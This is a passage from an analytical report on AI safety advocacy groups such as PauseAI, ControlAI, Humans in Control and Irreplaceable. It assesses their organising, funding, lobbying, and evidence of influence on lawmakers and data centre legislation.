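State legislators have noticed the opposition. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted almost 400 new bills on data centres over 12 months, nearly all of them in the states. Bills to introduce or increase incentives made up 32% of the bills in an earlier collection but 11% of those in the 2026 legislatures. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but the drop is probably too large to depend on how a few bills were classified.

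Most of this legislation concerns electricity, water, land and taxes. It may make AI more expensive to develop, but it doesn't determine how companies test their models or what they may release. Local officials have no power over those questions, and a resident who objects to cooling-fan noise may have no opinion on them. PauseAI and some other AI safety groups have added demands about data centres to their wider ones, which gives them something to ask of a town council.

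Data centres have also become an issue in federal elections. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio in November after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". But Democrats gained seats across the country that night, so the result is weak evidence that data centres decided the race. Senator Bernie Sanders and some senior House Democrats want a national moratorium, and Lansing expects the next Congress to debate one.

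President Trump has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", and he could veto a moratorium if Congress passed one.

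## PauseAI and other AI safety groups

PauseAI wants an international treaty that stops companies from developing more powerful general-purpose AI until researchers know how to keep it under control. Residents can stop a data centre by persuading one council to refuse it, but even Congress could not bring about a treaty alone. PauseAI and several newer groups still hope to put national politicians under the kind of pressure that council members feel, and most of these groups have concluded that they need people who meet in person. Almost every figure about their work comes from the groups themselves, often in an appeal for money.

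### From a Discord server to national chapters

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the letter inspired the group's name. Meindertsma built PauseAI on Discord, a chat service, where the first members joined and held weekly calls.

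At that stage PauseAI was an online-first community, and like the Save Darfur page, it had many members but few active ones. An early PauseAI progress list records more than 2,000 people on its Discord server and more than 100 volunteers, or about one volunteer for every 20 people. It also includes a $10,000-a-month advertising grant from Google, whose AI lab PauseAI later marched on.

Volunteers then started groups in their own countries, often alone, by handing out flyers or writing to policymakers. Most had never organised anything before. Some groups grew into national chapters, which again began with a Discord server and weekly calls. Others closed when the one or two people running them got busy or moved away, which is also how many Tea Party chapters ended.

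The central leadership had a different problem, because the people making decisions kept changing. About twenty people set PauseAI's direction, but different ones came to each meeting, and they made decisions on what the current leaders call a "sprawling Discord server". In December 2025 PauseAI began to replace this arrangement with a small paid team that answers to a board. Maxime Fournes, who had volunteered full-time for the movement for two years, mostly in France, became chief executive. The new team moved decisions into a shared database and adopted the rule that anything not written down does not exist. Occupy's assemblies had a similar weakness although they met in person, so PauseAI's problem probably came more from lacking a fixed group of decision-makers than from using Discord.

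PauseAI is now a federation of more than fifteen national groups. Each chapter adopts the same mission, public positions and code of conduct, but otherwise runs its own work. The global team coordinates international campaigns, handles important press requests and can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. Tea Party chapters had almost no central direction of this kind.

The leaders base their case for chapters on some of the research that started the wider debate, including McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, Centola's work on complex contagion and Han's on organising. They accept that broad publicity can spread an easy action, but expect volunteers to be better than posts at persuading friends and colleagues to take a controversial public position. They also want each chapter leader to train others to lead.

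Germany's chapter shows that starting a local group takes in-person work, even though online publicity helps bring people to events. A local leader first comes forward, either from the existing volunteers or through a related group. A full-time volunteer who looks after local groups then helps plan a first event, travels to the city, and helps with flyers and online publicity. The new group joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if its leader leaves.

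PauseAI gives similar advice in its guide for local organisers. It suggests setting up pages on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but says the best volunteers are often friends, classmates and colleagues, and that personal contact "works best to move people to action". The guide offers no figures to support this, though Han's field experiments had similar results. Groups often combine online and personal contact. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI in 2025, PauseAI used its online newsletter to invite readers to events in several countries.

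About 200 people now apply to volunteer with PauseAI each month, but this figure doesn't measure how many become active. PauseAI says newcomers are arriving faster than the federation can take them in. If so, it needs more people to train and supervise them, and more online publicity would not help much with that.

### Who can join an open server

Recruiting on an open server has another drawback. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman reports that the 20-year-old suspect had joined PauseAI's Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious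 young people even when nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause.

PauseAI began reorganising four months before the attack, so the attack can't explain the change. It does show how little the people who run an open forum know about its members, and how easily journalists can connect the group with any of them. Meeting in person doesn't guarantee discipline either. The head of PauseAI US told Goldman that she had thrown out two activists who wanted to break the law in peaceful protests. They founded Stop AI, which organises protests outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco. One founder disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI says it had removed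 both founders by the end of 2025 and remains committed to non-violence.

### PauseAI's marchers, emails and briefings

In February 2026 about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest so far, though it did not bring all the marchers itself, since groups concerned with AI's present harms helped to organise it. The turnout was less than one person for every two British constituencies. Extinction Rebellion's organisers claimed about 60,000 people on the busiest day of their 2023 protest. The march probably mattered more for its coverage by the BBC and others than as evidence that any MP could lose votes.

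Until recently PauseAI could not say how many people contacted politicians at its request. It then introduced Activoice, a tool that helps supporters send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Each chapter chooses which politicians to target. In the federation's first joint campaign, timed for an international AI summit in India, twelve chapters generated thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. As with the emails against Chat Control, one person may have sent several.

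A few thousand emails spread evenly over fourteen national parliaments would come to less than one per member. Sending them to a short list therefore makes sense, particularly if the first few contacts matter most, as Bergan's experiments suggest. In a later campaign about jobs, PauseAI France estimated that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails to selected decision-makers. If French politicians weighed emails and visits as American local officials did in the 47-to-1 experiment, 1,000 emails would count for about as much as 21 visits. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members, so it could probably make 21 visits as well.

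PauseAI's explanation of why emails work doesn't fit Activoice very well. Its leaders say that politicians care little about how well an email is written, and that emails work because they show constituents cared enough to find out whom to contact and think about what to say. Activoice spares constituents most of that effort. Its emails may still show a politician that somebody in the district worries about AI, but they are poor evidence of how much.

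The federation's clearest results with politicians came from smaller and more formal events. In February 2026 it held a conference at the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, a Czech MEP. The well-known AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the main speech, and eight MEPs attended. According to PauseAI, the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, to suggest extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards restricting development beyond certain capability levels unless companies met conditions. If PauseAI is right about the cause, this is a traceable change in what a lawmaker said. But Benifei had worked on AI regulation for years, and his suggestion was still far from being a rule.

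The German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its statement in favour of "red lines" for AI. In Britain, 60 policymakers signed an open letter from PauseAI UK to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Press coverage of the letter revealed that the company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed, but the timing alone is weak evidence, and the change was a company's decision rather than a law.

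### The money due to run out in October

PauseAI Global did all this on less than $600,000 over three years, or about $200,000 a year. This total understates the movement's true cost, because volunteers like Fournes did much of the work unpaid. In June 2026 its leaders announced that the money would run out in October. They said they needed at least $300,000 a year to keep the executive team and about $1 million to grow as planned. Fournes made an ambitious prediction, with more than 80% confidence, that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years.

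It isn't clear whether PauseAI Global found the money. In late November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, and wanted donors to act within weeks. Gates founded one of these groups, so is hardly neutral, but the appeal suggests that the shortage had not ended.

PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year, according to Joseph Miller, and the global organisation had paid for all of it. Under a new structure, national chapters become separate legal bodies that raise their own funds, and the global organisation could support PauseAI UK only until the end of June. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* who was impressed by the chapter's success with MPs asked whether it really had a month to find £25,000. PauseAI France, by contrast, supports itself and has its own staff. It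 had launched ten local groups in about six months, so it might well survive if the global team closed.

PauseAI was running out of money to pay its staff when it adopted the kind of federation that has helped older associations last. If the money ran out, the chapters would still know each other and could keep meeting, but nobody would be paid to coordinate a campaign in twelve countries or to replace a local leader who quit.

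### PauseAI US and its lobbying conference

PauseAI US, led from Berkeley, California, by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation from PauseAI Global. The separation confuses outsiders, and some critics doubt that anyone can judge the global group without looking at the history the two share. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI US vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. Both groups have received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Goldman describes as PauseAI's largest funder. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000, about as much as PauseAI Global had been spending in a year.

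PauseAI US planned to hold its first national conference on grassroots lobbying in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. It advertised for participants on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. It intended to train volunteers from around the country, send each of them to meet the staff of their own representative and senators, and finish with a demonstration outside the Capitol. PauseAI US had earlier explained that its lobbying and protests both aim to show elected officials that people want governments to cooperate on not building human-level AI.

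Elmore was on her way to Washington to prepare for the meetings and the demonstration when Altman's house was attacked, and she ended up answering questions about the attack instead. It isn't clear how many people took part in the conference or whether any office changed its position afterwards. One round of meetings probably changed little, since even the professional lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' experiments had no detectable effect that quickly. The KOSA parents kept returning to Washington for years.

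Volunteers' work after they return home may therefore matter more. PauseAI's guide for local groups includes a sample plan for an American organiser, with targets of 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents to congressional offices, meetings with those offices, and ten articles or letters in local newspapers. Divided among a representative and two senators, the targets amount to about 33 calls and letters combined per office. Fewer calls than that were enough in the Michigan experiment, but congressional offices are so much busier that 33 contacts spread over several months might not appear in a mail report.

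### One organiser in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in February 2026, tries to look larger to congressional offices by recruiting existing organisations instead of many individuals. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union joined early, but growth then slowed. The founder had expected to need at least fifteen member organisations before anyone in Congress would take the coalition seriously, but found that far fewer were enough for a useful meeting.

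The founder advises other organisers to ask for an in-person meeting at the nearest district office, where staff can often find time within a week. At the first of these meetings, the staff member was already worried about AI and had been urging the representative to take the risk more seriously. The representative kept replying that he needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority.

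After a security incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, the founder sent the office articles explaining what had happened. That led to a longer meeting with the aide who handles AI, who has since welcomed further updates. This resembles lobbying more than protest. Congressional aides cover many subjects and have little time to follow any of them, so someone who reliably sends useful information can become a trusted source.

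The work took between two and six hours a week. So far it has produced a continuing relationship with one House office, but no bill, vote or public statement. The founder acknowledges that this is a single case, and the office's staff were already sympathetic when the coalition approached them. An aide new to the subject might have been uninterested. The method takes little enough time that others could try it in twenty or thirty districts, which would show whether the Pittsburgh result was luck.

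### National campaigns with paid staff

ControlAI works mainly through its staff, who brief politicians and propose policies. Its *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI and asks visitors to take action, including by contacting their representatives. Fight Chat Control asks visitors to act in a similar way, but ControlAI also has people who can follow up an email with a meeting. In December 2025, scores of British parliamentarians joined its call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. No other group here can point to so many lawmakers taking a public position. But it is hard to tell how many joined because of a briefing and how many because constituents had written, and joining didn't commit anyone to vote for a particular bill.

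Humans in Control, an American group that Gates founded in January 2026, is trying to build a movement for the 2028 presidential election. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, has been its director since August. The group uses what it calls a snowflake model, in which paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then recruit their own teams. Volunteers give talks about AI in their communities, and the group planned a national day of talks for 14 November. It is concentrating on early primary states, because candidates campaign there in person and may not yet have settled their positions on AI.

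This strategy would give the group a chance to question politicians who need their votes, which the KOSA parents lacked with the Speaker. It will take at least another year to see whether the strategy works. Humans in Control itself says that starting teams proves only that people are willing to take part, and that the harder test is whether the teams keep going without close direction from staff.

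Irreplaceable, which began in August 2026, tried to hold large street protests much sooner. On 20 October it organised walkouts in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development and new laws from Congress. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). If every location had drawn the same number, about 1,200 people would have taken part. Some of the campus walkouts may have been much larger, so one small rally on a Tuesday is not a fair measure of the whole day, but it is a reason not to judge the protest's size by the number of cities listed.

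The group's founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions, so it could recruit through existing networks. Wise (2026), in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, calls the group "ostensibly" grassroots, noting that it was offering $2,000 a week for campaign work and that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit funded by effective altruists. Paying staff doesn't make a protest fake, and paid staff also built much of the technology for the SOPA blackout, but politicians could use the criticism to dismiss a small crowd.

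Irreplaceable and Humans in Control both raise a wide range of complaints. Protesters in San Francisco carried signs about data centres' water use, and Humans in Control's talks cover jobs, scams and child safety as well as the loss of control over AI. This range makes it easier to recruit people who have never worried about extinction. PauseAI also uses job losses to start conversations, but it tries to distance itself from general anti-AI feeling, partly because it fears that supporters would pull it away from its main demand. Occupy's experience suggests the fear is reasonable. A senator who hears from 500 people worried about jobs, water and human extinction could satisfy many of them without doing anything about the development of powerful AI.

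The newest proposal would return to organising online. In November 2026 the AI researcher Katja Grace published a plan for a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a short statement that AI poses a dire threat and then spread the word. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, suggests a private forum, guides to different ways of "making noise", such as ringing bells across a city at eight every evening, and perhaps a leaderboard of who has recruited the most members. A single statement would help keep the message consistent. But a leaderboard rewards recruitment, and members of the Save Darfur page recruited each other by the hundred thousand, yet most of them did nothing else.

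### What lawmakers have done so far

The table sets out what is known about each group's dealings with lawmakers and the crowds it has drawn:

| Group | Contact with lawmakers | Known turnout | Traceable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global and its chapters | Thousands of emails; briefings in Germany; conference for MEPs | About 300 in London | One MEP's suggestion on the EU code; 60 policymakers signed a letter |
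| PauseAI US | Planned meetings with House and Senate offices | Unknown | None known |
| Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition | Continuing relationship with one House office | Not a protest group | None |
| ControlAI | Staff briefings and an online contact tool | Not a protest group | Scores of British parliamentarians joined its call |
| Humans in Control | Mostly planned for the 2028 primaries | Unknown | None known |
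| Irreplaceable | Public demands to Congress | About two dozen in San Francisco | None known |

None of the changes in the last column is a vote or a new law. Some politicians have gone further than these groups' records would suggest. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause development of their most advanced models, but he may have reached that position without help from a chapter or an email campaign. The most important American vote on AI so far, the Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state laws, involved many groups with larger memberships and older ties to the senators than these groups have.

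Money is another possible explanation for any change. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, entered the 2026 elections with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. By October, committees in favour of AI safety had also become a major source of election funding, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The same month, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). A candidate who then promises to regulate AI may be responding to voters or to the prospect of campaign funding.

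### Expert persuasion or public pressure

Many people who work on AI safety doubt that recruiting the public is worth the time. Government decisions about advanced AI depend on technical questions, and a few well-informed officials might do more than thousands of worried voters. Some also fear what a mass movement would do. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says that colleagues seem to imagine the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that would be risky to wake, and that they worry a lot about getting the wrong regulations. Grace thinks both worries are exaggerated, because regulating AI too little would be far more dangerous than regulating it too much.

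Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. PauseAI's leaders acknowledge that governments agreed to earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong public movement. They reply that companies and governments have such strong incentives to keep developing AI that a treaty to stop them would need organised public support. A minister who is persuaded in a meeting may change their mind after an industry lobbyist visits.

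Supporters of public campaigns also distinguish between what people think and how much they care. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites polls in which large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia say AI is advancing dangerously fast. But few voters treat it as one of the most important issues, so a politician can agree with the majority and do nothing. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, urges people to write to their representatives, call them and visit them in person.

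The best evidence for this view is what some politicians have said. After the conference in Brussels, PauseAI reported that the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. The representative in Pittsburgh wanted to see that AI was a priority for his constituents before taking it more seriously. In both cases the arguments had apparently already reached the office, but the politician lacked a political reason to act on them.

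These accounts come from organisers whose groups offer to supply that missing support, and "show me the voters" can be a polite way of saying no. But the politicians may have been sincere, since congressional staff are often badly wrong about what their constituents think. A representative could easily believe that nobody in the district cares about AI when many people do.

So far, the statements that AI safety groups have won from lawmakers seem to owe more to briefings, letters and a conference than to marches or mass emails. This supports the case for expert persuasion, at least as a way to get politicians to say something. But those statements have not led to binding limits on AI development. This may be because persuaded politicians are waiting for pressure from voters, or because a pause is very hard to achieve by any method.

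PauseAI could help to separate these explanations. It is setting up a database to record each contact with a politician and the response. Its German chapter could, for example, brief 80 members of the Bundestag, then ask constituents of 40 of them, chosen at random, to write or visit. If those 40 were later more likely than the other 40 to speak or vote for limits on AI, that would be stronger evidence against the sceptics than two politicians' remarks. Comparing members who receive only emails with members who receive only visits from a local group would test the federation's decision to invest in chapters.
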